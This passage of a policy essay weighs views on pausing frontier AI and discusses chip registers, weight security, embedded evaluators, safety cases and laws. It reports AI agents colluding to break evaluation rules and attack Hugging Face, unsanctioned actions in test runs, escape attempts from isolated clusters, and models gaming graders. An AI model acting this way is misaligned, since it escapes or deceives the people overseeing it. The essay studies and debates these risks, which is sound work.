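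A failure that killed nobody led two competing companies to stop some of their work, and it was one of Amodei's two reasons for asking the whole industry to slow down. These pauses are relevant to the argument about the climber because they support the idea that small failures can teach people something. They give much less support to leaving out safeguards so that such failures occur. If the new monitoring system had been running in July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face and still had the 70,000 messages and files to publish. People might have paid less attention to an attack that never reached a victim, which is the kind of drawback to safeguards that Cappelen and colleagues describe.

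The pauses also lasted weeks, and OpenAI decided when each would end. A supporter of pacing can point out that the company stopped more than once during intense competition. A supporter of a halt can answer that it resumed each time without having to convince anyone outside the company, and that another agent got past its restrictions less than a month after the largest run restarted.

### How far the incident favours either view

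Both views made such an incident likely, so it is weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose someone gave each view a 50 percent chance, and thought an attack like this by late 2026 was 90 percent likely under the default-catastrophe view and 60 percent likely under the specific-stories view. After the attack, she should raise the default-catastrophe view to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. The attack would change her mind much more only if she had thought it very unlikely under the specific-stories view.

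The incident is more informative about narrower questions. It is evidence against the belief that companies can keep capable agents inside a test environment with the precautions they used in summer 2026. It partly supports Barak's account of bounded misalignment, because an interest in how the scoring worked is still related to the task. METR's finding gives no sign of a long-term plan to gain power.

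But the attack casts some doubt on Barak's conclusion that AI systems can safely monitor one another, because hundreds of agents cooperated in something none of them should have done. It doesn't refute him, since those agents were all taking part in the same evaluation, whereas Barak's monitor would have different instructions from the model it watches. Developers could test this by giving a monitor access to a similar message board and seeing whether it reports the other agents or joins them.

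Smaller violations do not seem to be rare. In August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent of runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 14 percent. At about 8 percent, a company that starts thousands of runs a day would have to expect hundreds of violations daily, most of them presumably minor.

On Hugging Face, about 58 percent of the agents joined in. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different tests and one counts agents while the other counts runs. There is still reason to expect groups to behave worse than the rate for separate runs implies, because an agent that finds a way around a rule can share it for others to copy. If each of 1,200 isolated agents had an 8 percent chance of breaking a rule, about 100 would break it. If the agents could communicate, those first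 few might be enough to involve several hundred more.

For someone with the specific-stories view, this finding identifies a path to harm that deserves more attention and measures such as cutting the connections between agents or monitoring what they exchange. Someone with the default-catastrophe view will ask how many similar interactions nobody has tested yet. Both can want the same experiments done next, but only the person with the specific-stories view is willing to have companies build stronger agents before the results are in.

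## Where the recommendations coincide

People who disagree about whether companies should build stronger AI can still support some of the same measures. Some measures lower the risk whichever view is right, as good security does if it stops both thieves and a hostile AI. A measure can also be useful now and make it easier to halt AI development later. For example, a register of AI chips would help officials catch smugglers today and help inspectors enforce a treaty later.

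The two sides may value the same measure differently. In the imaginary worlds described earlier, a measure that makes every path a tenth less likely lowers the total risk by 1.4 percentage points if there are three paths and by 3 points if there are ten. Another measure might have no direct effect but raise the chance of a successful halt by 10 points. If the halt would halve the probability of every path, this second measure lowers the risk by 0.7 points with three paths and 2.4 with ten. Someone who believes in the three-path world should support it only if it takes few resources or has other benefits.

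Karnofsky's earlier list, from 2023, had four interventions: alignment research, standards and monitoring, successful but careful AI projects, and information security. He considered how a small improvement in each might help, and how a large success in one might be enough even if the other three went badly. Small improvements should appeal most to people who think humanity may get lucky, and large successes to people who don't. Karnofsky, whose wife is the president of Anthropic, acknowledged that many people thought careful AI projects did more harm than good. Critics of Anthropic still say this, while security and standards have support from both sides.

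### Tracking chips and being able to stop

Frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain it. MIRI's draft treaty would use that leverage to enforce a halt. Governments also have reasons to track chips without a halt. In 2025, US legislators who wanted to stop chip smuggling to China introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. For someone with the specific-stories view, tracking chips provides better export controls and a list of who could train a dangerous model.

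Tracking chips delays hidden projects for a limited time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, a hidden project with a ninth of the chips used for today's largest models can match them in two years. With one eighty-first of the chips, it needs four. Governments therefore have to cut the number of hidden chips to a third for each extra year of delay. For someone with the default-catastrophe view, a register is useful only if governments later limit what the chips do and also restrict research on better algorithms. Someone who opposes a halt may worry that the register will make one too easy. That worry is weaker if the register covers only very large data centres, which governments can already find.

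Companies also need to be able to stop their own systems. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of running the models it covers.

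People who hold either view should want AI companies to be able to stop their own agents. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, a half-hour review after the first alert would still have left staff more than a day to do so. But a company's off switch doesn't affect its competitors, and it is reliable only while the AI can't disable it or deceive the people who use it.

### Protecting model weights

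A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without classifiers or monitors, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Almost every targeted safeguard inside a company therefore depends on keeping the weights secure. Any plan to slow down also depends on this, because a rival that steals the leading model immediately eliminates the lead. Karnofsky thought a few very good security specialists could make a large difference, and that companies could probably make theft difficult and unreliable even for a state.

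Security can also keep an AI from getting out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in restricted environments on computer clusters cut off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models then try to break out, reach the internet or contact agents that are supposed to be isolated from them. This tests the barriers against models about as capable as the ones inside, but it doesn't show whether the barriers would contain a superintelligence.

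OpenAI said its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays for frontier research. People who want AI to advance more slowly will welcome the delay, though it is a drawback for those who only want protection from theft. But on the default-catastrophe view, even perfect security would leave a dangerous AI in the hands of the company that built it.

### Reporting capabilities and incidents

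Companies often use a model internally long before they release it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period. A misaligned model might run without permission inside the company, for example, or try to corrupt its successor. Reports on internal models would help researchers with the specific-stories view find paths to catastrophe they have missed. They would also help governments that want to control the pace of AI development, which can't enforce a limit if they only see released products.

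OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, which shows how well they predict text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company hopes this will help establish a common measure of progress. Perplexity doesn't measure a model's intentions or its ability to hack a bank, so OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

Incident reports depend heavily on what counts as an incident. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants companies to count an attempt even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it. Suppose a model tries to escape 100 times and safeguards stop 90 of the attempts. A company that reports only the other ten accurately describes how often its safeguards failed but greatly understates how often the model misbehaves. The 90 unreported attempts are the more important warning if the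 next model is better at escaping.

Outsiders can check such reports only if employees can contradict them. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz points out that the firings, justified or not, may discourage others from speaking to evaluators. California protects certain AI employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. An evaluator from a non-profit is neither, so employees who speak to one may need separate protection.

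### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and examine how it develops its models. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An outsider who sees only the finished model also can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal work or responds properly to alerts.

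Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's arrangement is closer to the original promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team's six researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports, though it can ask METR to remove narrow kinds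 of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

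| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Agreed topics and approved staff | A few models and selected tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can request narrow removals | OpenAI can request removal of confidential details | No results on models that only OpenAI uses |

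Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the public won't see its results on internal models, where Apollo Research expects some of the worst dangers to arise.

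Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz adds that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

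More access also gives attackers more ways in. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its computer systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company could reduce this risk by having evaluators work on its premises and computers, as both Anthropic and OpenAI do.

Both views give reasons to support METR and other evaluators. Evaluators can find overlooked paths to harm before the harm occurs, which matters on the specific-stories view, and governments may believe their reports, which matters on the default-catastrophe view. But evaluators can only report what they find and cannot stop a training run.

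### Evidence that moves governments

Karnofsky thought a single convincing demonstration of an AI deceiving its developers could greatly strengthen the case for standards. People with the specific-stories view would use such a result to find a remedy, and people with the default-catastrophe view would hope it increased political will.

Researchers have published some results of this kind. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour whatever the grader seemed to reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has also testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

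Actual incidents have so far had more visible effects. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until a third party approved its safeguards. California sued in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Granting Florida's request would have some of the effect of a halt, but only on one company, and Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether the First Amendment allows it.

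A test may be less persuasive than an attack, but nobody has to be harmed first. It would probably have more influence if governments agreed beforehand on what result would make them act. Otherwise officials can treat a bad result as a technical fault for a company to fix, and a good one as proof that no regulation is necessary. People with the default-catastrophe view would still object that a scheming AI might pass the test.

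### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Schulz wanted to base safety cases partly on monitoring a model's reasoning. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), the company would have to make an "affirmative case" for certain models that it had identified the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels.

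Requiring companies to show that a training run is safe before they start it reverses the burden of proof in an if-then commitment, under which they must stop only when a test shows danger. Suppose reviewers examine 100 proposed runs and can show that 40 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but can't tell about the other 50. Under the if-then commitment, 90 runs go ahead, compared with 40 if companies must show safety first.

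OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed such a rule, saying that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, because AI changes in complex ways at each new level of capability and is harder to analyse than aviation or nuclear power.

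The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the guidelines in detail. The training team has to cover three layers of protection:

- Alignment: the team checks its training data and looks for flaws that would let the model earn rewards by cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
- Containment: the team secures the environment in which the model works and keeps records that nobody can alter.
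- Monitoring: the team watches for misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

Another employee then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. After the training team replies, the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also give auditors enough access to check the argument. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

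By November, OpenAI had said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. Altman had already said that safety cases had significant drawbacks but were well worth having.

### How one rule becomes a halt or a permit

Suppose a regulator allows a training run only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. An assessor might think there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerously misaligned, a 10 percent chance that it could then escape containment, and a 10 percent chance that monitors would miss the escape. Multiplying these gives a one in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, so the run can go ahead. For this assessor, the rule works like ordinary regulation, in which a developer gathers evidence, strengthens weak safeguards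 and gets a permit.

Another assessor considers a run that might produce superintelligence and puts each of the three chances at 90 percent. The combined chance is 73 percent, so the regulator must refuse. Better evidence of alignment may not change this. If it lowers the assessor's estimate of the chance of misalignment to 5 percent, the combined chance is still 4 percent, or 40 times the limit. When nobody can rely on containment and monitoring, the case depends almost entirely on proving alignment, and the developer would have to reduce the chance of misalignment to about one in 800. On the default-catastrophe view, nobody can do this with present methods, so the rule has almost the same effect as a halt.

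Both assessors might give the lower figures for today's models and approve them. The rule would then postpone their disagreement until a company proposed something much more powerful, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would stop development now. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending its halt, such as years of success at alignment, in effect require a safety case for superintelligence. The shared rule has the advantage that people can adopt it before they agree on whether anyone will ever meet that requirement.

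OpenAI has accepted a condition of this kind for one capability, fully autonomous self-improvement of AI. BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its position that nobody should pursue this "unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI also said the decision must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. A government could turn this position into a strict ban or a modest licensing rule, depending on what evidence of safety it accepted.

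Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He is uneasy about listing the remaining risks one by one, because a list that is complete for a familiar machine can still omit the way a much more intelligent system would cause harm. People with the specific-stories view may reply that nobody can prove the absence of unknown dangers, and that a rule requiring such proof would block harmless work. The two sides can therefore agree on a rule while disagreeing about how far a safety case must account for unknown dangers.

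Who judges matters as much as the standard of proof. The senior leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, which loses money when a release is late. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Sean Heelan, a security researcher he quotes, thinks OpenAI still assumes that training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan wants it to guarantee first that its models won't interfere with anyone else's systems. If the burden of proof were really reversed, OpenAI would have to wait until it could give that guarantee.

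In December, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass. A lenient version might require only what companies already do, but a strict one could soon stop some projects, since OpenAI's newest models have become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

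### Laws and the White House accord

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of this kind. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, appoint independent experts to test a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. However, a company could still train and use the same model elsewhere.

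The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks to be acceptable, and to explain why in a report to the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. The companies make the first judgement themselves and can define much of what "acceptable" means.

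Several American states have also passed laws on frontier AI, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act is mainly a transparency measure and doesn't require developers to persuade the state that a model is safe before training it. California also requires safety plans and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the EU's requirements, covers some internal use of models if the risk comes from an AI getting around human oversight.

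In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls and independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force, but OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November pilots. OpenAI also presents the limited access in those pilots as support for its commitments, which shows that a general promise of outside assessment does little to determine how much access assessors get. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told The Associated Press in September that companies will control such oversight until they make their commitments firm and public.

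Neither the EU nor New York has a register of AI chips or requires a regulator to approve training runs in advance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could at least define what a good safety case contains. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few powerful companies in one country agree on standards and speed limits for everyone. A government regulator could answer part of that objection by writing the standard itself and letting outsiders challenge a company's safety case before training begins.
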